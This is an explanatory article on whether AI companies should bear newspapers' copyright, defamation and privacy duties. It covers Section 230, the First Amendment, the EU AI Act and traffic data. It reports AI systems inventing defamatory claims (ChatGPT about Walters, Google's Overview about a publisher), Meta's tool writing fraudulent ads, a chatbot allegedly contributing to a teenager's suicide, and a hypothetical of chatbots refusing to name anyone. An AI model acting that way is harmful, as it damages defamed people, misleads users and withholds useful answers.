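# Journalism's copyright, defamation and privacy rules for AI companies, and whether AI summaries take readers from the news

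## How AI systems answer questions about the news, and what publishers object to

AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions about current events. Someone who wanted to know what a court decided yesterday used to use a search engine, pick a link and read an article. Now they can read a few paragraphs that an AI system wrote, often from that same article. Such text is an AI answer, whether it appears in a chatbot or on a search page.

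News publishers make two complaints about AI answers. The first, the same-rules argument, is that a company whose system tells the public the news should have the legal duties of a news outlet, such as answering in court for false statements about people. The second is that AI answers built from journalism replace visits to the sites that paid for the reporting, and so take revenue from them, which publishers call cannibalisation. AI companies dispute both complaints, and much of the dispute is about what happens to an article after a newspaper publishes it.

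### From the reporter to the AI answer

In an invented case, a reporter at a city newspaper hears that the water utility has found lead in school taps. She files a records request, waits six weeks for the test results, finds that 11 of the city's 40 schools exceeded the legal limit, and interviews the utility's director. An editor checks the figures, a lawyer reads the paragraphs about the director, and the paper publishes the article on its website at 6 a.m.

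By then the paper has already spent nearly all the money the article will cost. The New York Times is at the expensive end. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, said in *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)*, a speech of 1 June 2026, that it produced nearly half a million articles, photos, videos and podcasts in 2025 at a cost of over $2 billion. That is more than $4,000 each on average.

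Soon after a news article is published, programs called crawlers fetch the page, save a copy and follow its links to other pages. Search engines have run crawlers since the 1990s, and AI companies now run their own. A site's owner can post a text file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that should stay away and the parts of the site they should leave alone. A crawler's operator can ignore the file, and the 2022 technical standard for robots.txt states that its rules are not a form of access control. To block crawlers, an owner has to put up a paywall or refuse their requests at the server. Even these measures may fail. Sulzberger cited a study, which he did not name, that found about 30% of AI bots' collecting violated explicit restrictions, including some behind paywalls.

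The saved copy of the lead article can then serve two quite different purposes, training and grounding.

Training uses large amounts of text to adjust a language model's internal numbers so that it learns to write. The model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and shifts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. Each article has only a faint effect on the numbers, and the model stores no file of its text, but models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially ones that occurred many times in the training text. Training ends weeks or months before the public can use the model, so a model that finished training in the spring contains nothing of an article published that autumn.

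Grounding, which engineers also call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), fills that gap. If a parent asks a chatbot whether the water at her daughter's school is safe, the system turns her question into search queries and sends them to an index, a searchable catalogue of copied web pages. It gets back the most relevant pages or passages and adds their text to the model's input alongside the question. The model then writes an answer from them, perhaps with a small link to the source newspaper. The process takes seconds, doesn't change the model itself, and repeats each time someone asks.

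For news, grounding probably matters more than training, because most of a news article's value comes from being recent. Even if a publisher kept its work out of every training set, its new stories would still appear in AI answers within hours if the systems could fetch them. Sulzberger objects to both uses, and complains that the taking happens "countless times every single day".

Readers can get AI answers from chatbots or search engines. A chatbot such as ChatGPT has its own website or app, and may answer from its training alone or base its answer on web pages. An AI Overview is a summary with links to its sources that Google shows on a search results page without the user asking for it. AI Mode is Google's conversational search, where an AI answer replaces the usual list of links. Both Google products use the same index as ordinary search, according to *Is AI Replacing Search?* by Similarweb,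 a firm that estimates web traffic.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) explains that a Google search squarely about breaking news brings up a row of links to original reporting instead of an AI Overview, while a search for the context behind the news can bring up an Overview. So a reader who searches for the results of a city's lead tests on the morning they are reported might well reach the newspaper's story. A reader who searches a week later for how lead gets into school taps might read only Google's summary.

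### How the article earns its cost back

A news site earns money from an article in a few ways, most of which start with a visit. Advertisers pay by the number of times people see an advertisement. In a hypothetical but plausible case, 100,000 visits to a page with four advertisements, at $5 per thousand views, bring in $2,000. Subscriptions also depend on visits, though less directly. If one visitor in a thousand subscribes at the paywall for $100 a year, the same 100,000 visits bring in $10,000. The reporting costs the same whether ten people read the article or a million do, so each lost visit reduces the paper's income and saves it almost nothing.

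Many of those visits are referral traffic, meaning the reader followed a link from another service, usually a search engine. Sulzberger describes the old arrangement as a lopsided but real exchange. Google took most of the advertising money but sent readers to publishers, who could show them advertisements or sell them subscriptions. The exchange had not kept newspapers prosperous. By his figures, their advertising income fell by 80% over two decades, most of which passed before ChatGPT existed.

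Licences bring publishers income that doesn't depend on readers visiting their sites. News agencies have always sold their reports to other outlets, and some publishers now sell AI companies the right to use their articles. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026), published by the trade outlet Press Gazette, is a running list of these deals and of the lawsuits against AI companies. A lawsuit can also end in a deal, as when the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its suit against OpenAI with a commercial agreement. The *Times* has signed licences as well. Sulzberger doubts that such payments will make up for lost readers, and says that many smaller outlets have had no offers.

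### What the law asks of a newspaper

Copyright gives the owner of a text or photograph control over copying it. A newspaper therefore needs permission for the pictures, agency reports and long extracts that it prints. It doesn't need permission to report a fact, because copyright protects the way a writer expresses information, not the information itself. A rival paper may run a story on the 11 schools an hour later without infringing copyright, so long as it uses its own words. The law also permits some unlicensed copying, such as brief quotation. In the United States the main defence is fair use, which courts judge on four factors, including harm to the market for the copied work.

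Defamation law deals with false statements that damage someone's reputation. If the article wrongly stated that the utility's director had hidden the test results, the director could sue the newspaper. Showing that the paper had only repeated what a source told it would generally not be a defence, because a person who repeats a libel is liable for it, with exceptions such as fair reports of court proceedings. In the United States, public figures must also prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In England the publisher usually has to prove that the statement was true. A lawyer read the draft because of these rules, which are also part of the reason newspapers print corrections.

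Privacy law can apply to true statements, such as a report naming a pupil with lead in her blood. American courts seldom punish the press for accurate reporting on a matter of public concern, while European courts weigh the person's private life against the public's interest in knowing. European data protection law also requires anyone who handles information about identifiable people to have a lawful ground for doing so, keep the information accurate and, in many cases, let people see, correct or delete it. A journalistic exemption relieves journalists of parts of these duties, because investigative reporting would be close to impossible if the people being investigated could demand the reporter's notes.

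Courts are still working out how far each of these bodies of law binds a company whose system writes AI answers.

### How many people use AI answers for news

The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys news audiences every year for its Digital News Report. In 2026 it found that 10% of respondents worldwide used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year before. Only 1% called AI their main source. Use was highest in the youngest age group, at 17%, against 5% in the oldest, and also high among people who already follow the news closely. Among people who used chatbots for news in 45 markets, 42% said they asked follow-up questions about a story, 35% got the latest news and 34% got a summary.

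The institute also asked people in 27 markets how often they clicked through to the original source. Just 4% of all respondents said they always or often did so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search. Most of that gap exists because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. The 4% is therefore close to half of chatbot news users, which is considerably more than publishers' complaints suggest. People tend to overstate how often they click, though, and the institute cautions against relying on their recall.

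AI Overviews reach far more people because they come with searches people were already making. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* reports that they appear on more than 43% of US searches. The share a year earlier is less certain. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) reports a rise from about 15%, based on a Similarweb chart, but Similarweb's own article on AI and search gives roughly a third. The Roundtable piece also cites an estimate of 48% for mid-2026 from Semrush, a marketing-software firm. The current level, somewhat under half, is therefore more certain than the speed of the increase. These figures cover all searches, not just those about the news. AI Mode is still much smaller, with 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October data, according to Goodwin (2026) in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

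### The publishers' case and the companies' reply

Sulzberger gave his speech in Marseille, at the World News Media Congress, to news executives from more than 60 countries. He is a party to the dispute, since the *Times* is suing OpenAI, its partner Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity. Other American papers had already said similar things. Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025) reported that in March 2025 more than 60 dailies owned by the investment firm Alden prepared a joint editorial against AI policy proposals from OpenAI and Google. Axios added that such editorials typically come from the newspaper groups' leadership, not from each paper's editorial board.

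His argument about cannibalisation is that AI companies pay for the talent, computing power and energy they need, but not for the data. They use publishers' articles to answer the questions that used to bring publishers their readers. As publishers lose readers, he argues, they lose advertising and subscriptions and employ fewer reporters, and eventually AI systems run short of new facts. He does not object to competition itself, and said he would welcome it if technology companies hired their own reporters. He estimated that less than half of 1% of private AI investment goes to the people and companies whose work supplies the data, but the estimate is rough because the terms of most deals are secret.

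Sulzberger spent less of the speech on the same-rules argument. He complained that AI companies neither track nor correct their systems' errors, and he pointed to a warning from Microsoft that its Copilot assistant was "for entertainment purposes only". He also cited research by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, which he said found that leading assistants significantly misrepresented the news in nearly half of their answers. That count included poor sourcing as well as wrong facts, and the researchers tested the versions available in 2025. He asked lawmakers to make AI companies legally responsible for defamatory content that their systems generate, but he made no request about privacy.

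Sulzberger rejected the companies' arguments that innovation depends on free use of text, that licensing deals are slow and costly, that fair use covers what they do, and that America will fall behind China if they have to pay. He also rejected their argument that they take only facts, which nobody owns. This last argument has some force in the lead case, because the parent wanted a number and a list of schools, and a rival newspaper could have printed both without paying. Sulzberger answered that a chatbot can state the facts only because its maker first copied the whole article. Both points can be true, so the remaining questions are whether the law allows that copying and whether the chatbot's answer takes more than facts.

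After the *Times* sued, OpenAI also accused the newspaper of manipulating its prompts and picking its examples from many attempts, according to Fortune (2024). The newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that OpenAI had in effect conceded using the *Times*'s work to build ChatGPT. OpenAI was disputing how often ChatGPT reproduces *Times* text, while Crosby was objecting to the use of that text to build it. Few publishers can afford such a lawsuit, as Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026) noted. The *Times* had by then spent over $20 million on its case in two and a half years.

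About 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google, and Similarweb found no change in that share between September 2025 and May 2026. This seems to support the AI companies on whether chatbots take readers from publishers, since people have added chatbots to search without giving search up. But Similarweb acknowledges that the figure counts people rather than questions, so someone could keep using Google for shopping while taking every question about the news to ChatGPT. The figure also doesn't measure the effect of AI Overviews, which appear on the same page as the search results. To measure that, a publisher needs to know how many people saw the summary and clicked anyway. Google's Search Console reports now give site owners part of that information by separating out clicks from AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews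 & AI Mode*.

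## Is an AI company a publisher?

The argument for applying the same rules to AI companies begins with a comparison to human staff. If a company hired people to write its summaries, it would be liable for their errors. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Sanders (2026) see no reason to excuse the company because software now does the writing. They were responding to a Munich court's ruling that Google is liable for what its AI Overviews state.

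The argument for treating AI companies as publishers is that AI answers tell the public about current events, and that a company's legal duties should depend on what its service does, whether or not a person wrote the words. On this view, AI companies now escape the duties that newspapers have, so lawmakers and courts should extend those duties to them. Each step is less simple than it looks, but the most doubtful is the claim that AI companies escape these duties. In the United States, whether they do depends largely on a statute called Section 230.

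### An answer that only one person reads

AI answers do tell the public about current events, since many people now read chatbots' replies and AI Overviews. But a newspaper prints one text for everybody, while a chatbot writes a new one for each person who asks, and may answer the same question differently the second time. If the parent who asked about lead in the school taps gets an answer that falsely accuses the water utility's director of hiding the test results, nobody else sees that answer.

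In defamation law, a statement counts as published even if only one person reads it. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) gives the example of an AI summary that contains a damaging falsehood about someone the reader is thinking of hiring.

The difference matters more in practice, because the director would hear about a false newspaper article the morning it ran but will probably never hear about the chatbot's answer. If she does, a printed correction makes little sense, since the wording exists only in one person's chat history and the next parent may get a different version. A duty to correct would have to apply to the system's future answers.

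### What a newspaper's rules contain

Legal duties mostly depend on what a service does, and they apply to more than newspapers. Defamation law binds anyone who tells a third person something false and damaging, including someone writing a private letter. There is no separate list of press duties from which AI companies are exempt. Much of the law developed with journalism in mind protects the press rather than imposing duties on it.

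The best-known protection in America is the actual malice rule, which the Supreme Court established in 1964 when it ruled for the *New York Times*. An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement in the newspaper that contained factual errors about him. The Court reasoned that people inevitably make false statements in free debate and that fear of ruinous damages would make them censor themselves.

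The fair-report privilege, which covers reports of official proceedings, is just as important to a local paper. If a council member accuses the utility's director at a public hearing of hiding the test results, the paper may report the accusation, even if it later proves false, provided the report is fair and accurate. Some American courts also recognise a "neutral reportage" privilege for accurate reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. Other courts reject it, and Volokh points out that it does not protect a reporter who gets the charge wrong. An AI answer stating that a council member accused the director of hiding the results would have a good claim to the fair-report privilege. But a summary has to shorten its source, and one that reduced this to "the director hid the results" would lose that claim.

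English law protects some reporting in the public interest. *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?* (Huq, 2026) describes how the House of Lords, in *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), made this protection depend on whether the publisher had acted responsibly. In 2013 Parliament replaced the *Reynolds* defence with one for publishers who reasonably believed that publishing the statement was in the public interest. An AI company would have difficulty using the newer defence, because its staff hold no belief about a sentence they haven't read. Data protection law has a separate journalistic exemption.

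An AI company that took on a newspaper's duties could therefore ask for these protections too. The actual malice rule would be the most valuable, because a company that has never seen a false answer can truthfully deny knowing that it was false. Volokh thinks that if the person complains and the company takes no reasonable steps to stop the same falsehood from recurring, its knowledge and inaction would probably amount to actual malice. But a public figure would usually have no remedy for the answers that came before the complaint, which supporters of the same-rules argument may not intend.

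### Newspaper, carrier, manufacturer or toolmaker

An AI company resembles a newspaper in one important way, because it shapes what its system writes. It chooses the training text and adjusts the model with human feedback, which Volokh likens to a publisher hiring reporters and setting newsroom procedures. Schneier and Sanders add that rewriting other people's words in AI Overviews is an exercise of editorial discretion. But an AI company decides only how its system will generally behave, and doesn't approve each output as a newspaper approves each story. Volokh quotes another scholar, Peter Salib, who argues that the makers of systems such as GPT-4 aren't trying to communicate a message of their own, since the systems are meant to be able to produce almost any text.

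A carrier, such as a phone company, transmits whatever its customers say and is not liable for it. Courts have treated search engines somewhat like carriers because they mainly point to pages that other people wrote. This comparison fits an AI answer that quotes a newspaper and links to it, but it fits badly when the answer includes a claim found in none of its sources.

Treating an AI company as the maker of a product changes who can sue. A defamation claim belongs to the person the false statement is about, whereas a product claim belongs to the person the product injured, often the user. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes a case in which two foragers relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what it identified as safe, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* that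 the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. If an AI answer wrongly tells a parent that the water at her child's school is safe and the child falls ill, the rule for publishers would probably leave the family with no claim. Requiring AI companies to pay readers for bad information would therefore hold them to a stricter rule than newspapers.

Finally, an AI system can be described as a tool, like a camera or a word processor. This description is fair when someone tells a chatbot to invent a scandal about a neighbour and then posts the result. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) quotes Jess Miers, a law professor who thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable if the user deliberately got round its reasonable safeguards. The comparison is much weaker for news, because the user has usually only asked a question.

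Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline refused to honour. The airline argued that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and found for the passenger.

A single company can fit several of these descriptions, depending on what its users ask. American law distinguishes the cases by who supplied the harmful words.

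### How Section 230 works

The central sentence of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service or its users as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". If a reader posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the reader but not Facebook. The statute does not affect publishers' copyright claims, because one of its exceptions covers intellectual property.

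The same sentence protects newspapers. A newspaper isn't liable for a reader's comment under its online article about the lead tests, but it is liable for the article. American law applies the same rule here to newspapers and technology companies. European law protects both less, and in *Delfi v. Estonia* in 2015 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a news portal could be liable for comments its readers had written.

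The difficult cases arise when the service helped shape the content. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Many courts apply a material contribution test, under which a service loses protection if it contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the test with a dispute over the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. The site kept its protection for a blank box in which users described the flatmate they wanted, even if some wrote something discriminatory. It lost protection for search tools it built to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.

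The same test protected Google in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*. A snippet in Google's search results wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a case about indecency with a child. Google's software had made small automatic changes to text from someone else's page, such as removing spaces and altering the font. The court held that these changes did not materially contribute to the alleged libel.

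Volokh argues that Section 230 would not apply if an AI Overview made the same suggestion in a sentence the system composed, since the system would no longer be quoting. The damage to the man's reputation could be identical, but he would have a possible claim only if the system wrote the sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a service's duties depend on what it does, because the outcome depends on who wrote the words.

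### Does Section 230 cover AI answers?

Many lawyers think that Section 230 does not protect AI companies for text their systems compose, and the two politicians who wrote the law agree. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, said in 2023 that it would not be a defence when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, told a conference in February 2026 that it "should not protect AI companies over claims about the content they generate" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Their views don't bind a court, but they match the ordinary meaning of the statute's phrase "in whole or in part".

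When a reader posts a libel, Section 230 protects the website, but the victim can still sue the reader. A libel invented by a chatbot has no human author, so Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, argues that immunity for AI companies would create a gap that defamation law has never had before. She wrote in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to the output of generative AI.

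The Congressional Research Service also set out the opposing case, that ChatGPT generates text only when a user prompts it and builds its replies from text that other people published. Two federal trial courts have protected search engines for suggested search terms, and a language model in some ways works like autocomplete that produces much longer text. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, draws on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision that Twitter was not liable for recommending posts by the Islamic State. The comparison is loose, because that decision was about aiding terrorism and users had written the posts. Volokh answers the wider argument by saying that people also write by rearranging words they have come across elsewhere, and they are still liable for what they write.

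The companies' argument is strongest when the falsehood came from a source. If the city newspaper had wrongly reported that the director hid the results, and an AI answer repeated the claim with a link, the harmful information would have come from someone else, even though the system chose the wording. The Congressional Research Service quotes scholars who place AI products on a spectrum between a search engine that retrieves and a "creative engine". Grounded answers, which include most answers about recent news, fall somewhere in the middle. A claim that appears in none of the linked pages is much closer to the creative end.

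Miers regards AI companies as at least partial creators of what their chatbots write, but she opposes a blanket exclusion of generative AI from Section 230 because AI systems also rank, sort and lightly edit other people's material, activities the law has long covered. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed such an exclusion in 2023, but Congress has not passed it.

On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg in California reached different results on Section 230 in two cases about fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's platforms. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text, and Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. He wrote that the scammers had given the tool its ideas, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's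 algorithms had spread the advertisements more widely, and he held that Section 230 barred the claim.

In June, Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* investors' suit anyway because, if the false statements were Meta's, the claim was really one of securities fraud, which a federal statute prevented them from bringing under state law. A company without Section 230 protection still has every ordinary defence. The law professor Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, expected this ruling to attract far less attention than the first.

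Section 230 has also become less useful to companies in general. Part of its value was that judges threw out weak cases early, before legal costs mounted. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that it is only a defence against liability and does not give immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that early dismissal was the whole point of the law. The decision concerned social media companies, but AI companies that invoke Section 230 in the same states will face the same rule.

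Under American law, AI companies mostly do not escape a newspaper's duties. Character.AI, a chatbot company facing a suit over a teenager's death, had not raised Section 230 as a defense, according to a commentator quoted in Fortune (2025). OpenAI defeated a radio host's libel suit on ordinary defamation grounds. Victims still lack certainty and an affordable way to bring a claim. A witness before the Senate Commerce Committee argued that Section 230 already excludes AI output and that Congress should say so before lower courts decide otherwise. That would be a smaller step than extending a duty to AI companies, because they probably have it already.

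### Is a chatbot's output speech?

American newspapers' legal protections come largely from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech. If an AI answer isn't speech, an AI company could have a newspaper's duties without those protections.

A federal judge in Florida considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after forming an emotional attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to his death. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because the chatbot produced speech that its users were entitled to receive.

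On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. According to Huq, she accepted that the defendants could rely on their users' right to receive information, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. Conway also drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in another case, whether any human being has made an expressive choice when an AI model decides. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court took the question further.

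In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman called the judge plainly wrong to doubt that the chatbot's output is speech, since speech is stringing words together. He saw the real uncertainty as who is speaking. He also noted that the defendants relied on their users' rights, which let them avoid saying whether they were publishers and left them free to deny it if someone sued them for defamation. The same-rules argument has some force here, because a company that wants a publisher's constitutional rights has a weak case for refusing a publisher's liability.

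Some argue that AI output is not speech because nobody means anything by it. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, told the *Garcia* court that language models generate text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. A column in Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* makes a similar argument.

Volokh's strongest reply rests on the rights of readers. American courts protect people's right to receive foreign propaganda, corporate statements and the works of dead authors. A state law that forbade chatbots to criticise the government would harm readers whether or not the system had anything to express. The Supreme Court also adopted the actual malice rule in 1964 partly to protect the public, since fear of damages would narrow what people could read. If judges accept this reasoning, the rule will probably cover AI companies as well.

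Under either view, a company could still be liable for defamation, because the First Amendment has never protected all defamation. *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* (Lyons, 2026) makes this point and argues that *Garcia* was a claim about the chatbot's words, regardless of what the lawyers called it. Huq argues that in Europe a developer should be able to invoke freedom of expression for a chatbot's output, but that a court would then weigh it against other people's rights. The London courts did this when Bloomberg published confidential details of a criminal investigation, and the person under investigation won.

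### Nobody reads the answers first

Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, objects to treating AI companies like newspapers because a newspaper can review every sentence before it appears and an AI developer can't. A developer liable for every sentence would have to use blunt methods, such as blocking whole subjects. In the lead case, the chatbot might refuse to name anyone at the water utility, even in accurate and useful answers.

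Schneier and Sanders accept that liability could make some AI products unprofitable, but they see no reason for the law to accommodate systems that people can't trust, whether human or automated. They estimate that AI Overviews produce 16,000 faulty summaries every second, based on tests that found errors in about 10% of them and on more than five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces an Overview. If the share is nearer the 43% that Similarweb found in the United States, the figure is about 7,000. As they acknowledge, most of these errors would defame nobody, so the figure is a better guide to reliability than to the likely number of lawsuits.

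Seeborg faced a version of the same objection in *Bouck*, where Meta argued that software had approved the fraudulent advertisements with no person involved. He replied that Meta had chosen to use software for the task and could not then claim ignorance. Goldman thought Seeborg had dealt too quickly with the hard question of when a company knows what its software has processed.

Volokh's approach requires less of AI companies, because a company that acts on complaints doesn't have to check every sentence. A careful newspaper also acts on complaints after publication, but the approach leaves the AI's first readers with the false answer. For private individuals, who don't have to prove actual malice, he suggests a court could ask whether the company failed to use a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the errors.

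Strict liability would make the objection irrelevant, because a company would pay for certain harms however careful it was, even if it couldn't check each answer. In *Strict liability* (2026), Desai, a professor of business law, considers two forms for AI. One applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, and he thinks it could cover software that escapes its developer's control. But it doesn't apply to activities in common usage, so it is a poor fit for chatbots that the public uses every day. He also warns that strict liability achieves little if damages are low. In 1929, for example, the law regarded aviation as abnormally dangerous but capped damages at $8,300.

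The other form is liability for defective products. Courts used to exclude software because it is intangible, but Desai reports that this is changing, and that a suit in which the court treated Character.AI's software as a product contributed to the company's recent bankruptcy filing. In *Garcia*, Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. A false sentence about a water utility looks much more like expression than design. Tone argues that strict liability makes sense for a car's accelerator, which a buyer can't inspect, but that people can weigh ideas and reject them. That is less convincing for a plain factual error, because someone who asks a chatbot for a test result usually can't weigh the number it gives.

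Strict liability for AI answers about the news would go further than the rules for newspapers. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court barred states from imposing defamation liability without some fault, though it has since confined that limit mainly to matters of public concern. If AI answers are speech, the same limit should apply to them. A duty to act on complaints would be closer to the American rules for newspapers.

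### Labels and editorial responsibility in Europe

The European Union's AI Act includes a version of the newspaper comparison. Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system for professional purposes, to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". They don't have to disclose this if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Both conditions are necessary, so a company can't avoid disclosure just by accepting responsibility for text that had no human review or editorial control.

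The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Some confusion arose because lawmakers gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with a neighbouring rule, Article 50(2), which requires providers to mark AI output in a form that machines can detect. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, both describe the delay as covering only the marking rule. The web page for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary compliance guide, could be read as giving older systems extra time for labels too. The difference no longer matters for new publications now that 2 December has passed.

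A newspaper that puts a three-line AI summary above its own article doesn't have to label it if an editor checks the summary and the paper takes responsibility for it. If software posts the summary automatically, without editorial control, the paper must label it. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that media companies that sign the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures for this exception. Separately, the AI system's provider is responsible for the machine-readable mark, and guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in July list AI-generated summaries among the texts that need one.

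An AI company would find the exception much harder to use, since nobody reviews its answers one by one. It is also less clear that the labelling duty covers every answer. An AI Overview that Google shows to anyone who types a certain question looks like a text published to inform the public. A chatbot's reply to one parent fits those words less naturally, though a thousand parents may ask the same thing.

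The Commission's guidelines state that whether a text is illegal should depend only on the laws that govern the content, so a label doesn't settle the question. If the newspaper's summary falsely accused the utility's director of hiding the test results, she could sue the paper whether or not the summary was labelled. The paper could not defend itself by saying that a machine had written the sentence.

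## Defamation by a machine

If an AI answer, rather than the newspaper, accused the utility's director of hiding the test results, she would have to prove the same things against the company behind it. The wording varies among American states, but she must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about her to someone else, with some degree of fault, and that it caused harm. Judges developed these requirements in cases where a person had chosen the words, and lawyers could ask that person what they had read and whom they had called. Nobody at OpenAI or Google can answer such questions about a sentence in a chatbot's reply, because nobody there has seen it.

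Few courts have faced the problem so far. In *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on his law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh counted the eighth and ninth U.S. suits over defamation by AI. Most of the earlier ones had settled or were still going. Three courts have explained their decisions at some length. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, a Munich court ruled against Google a year later, and in July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams (2026) let *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* go ahead in Delaware.

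### Whether the answer stated a fact

The Georgia case began in May 2023, when Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-news site AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. According to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary of the ruling, Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document, and ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read it. Riehl kept trying, and ChatGPT eventually produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, identified as the foundation's treasurer, of embezzlement. Walters is a radio host who campaigns for gun rights. The real complaint accused the attorney general of harassing the foundation and made no accusation against Walters.

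Riehl had a copy of the complaint and sat on the foundation's board. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false, and nobody else received it. Walters sued anyway. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 without a trial. Her first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had just replied that it couldn't open the link, and when Riehl asked for news coverage of the case, it replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit. OpenAI's terms warned of mistakes, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up.

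The notices about the link and the cutoff date are a stronger reason than the terms of use, because they concerned that particular answer. A newspaper article that admitted its reporter had not been able to open the court file would also look unreliable. The terms of use covered every answer ChatGPT gave. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* argues that such a general warning can't prevent liability, just as a newspaper couldn't protect itself by printing on its front page that it may sometimes publish inaccurate information. Someone who passes on a rumour is liable even though they imply that it may be untrue. The person defamed also hasn't agreed to the terms, even if the user has. Volokh accepts that labelling the text as fiction could work, but AI companies don't do this because they sell their products as reliable.

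*Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends Cason's approach because it rewards companies for being open about errors and working to reduce them. The approach also leaves journalists responsible for checking what a chatbot tells them, since a newspaper that printed the accusation would have been much easier to sue. That is sensible for journalists, but the parent who asks about the water utility has no seat on its board, no court file to check the answer against and no editor to catch a falsehood. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, is unsympathetic to Walters but points out that nobody can win a case of this kind if general disclaimers are enough.

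In Delaware, Google relied on Cason's ruling, but it helped little. Adams noted that Delaware law requires only that the recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, not that he believed it. She also refused to consider Google's warnings at that stage, because nothing before her showed what they said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read the false answers saw them.

### The Munich court's answer to the disclaimer

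The claimants in Munich were two publishing companies in the same group, one of which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. A search on 20 January 2026 combined the name of one of them with *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". According to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, the AI Overview opened with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Under headings such as "Typical Scams", it described subscription traps, invoices that followed phone calls nobody had made, and frequent changes of company name. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention either publisher.

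For about two decades, German courts had treated search engines as "indirect interferers", which pass on other people's statements and have to act only when someone reports an obvious violation. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Munich court instead treated Google as a direct interferer, responsible for its own statements.

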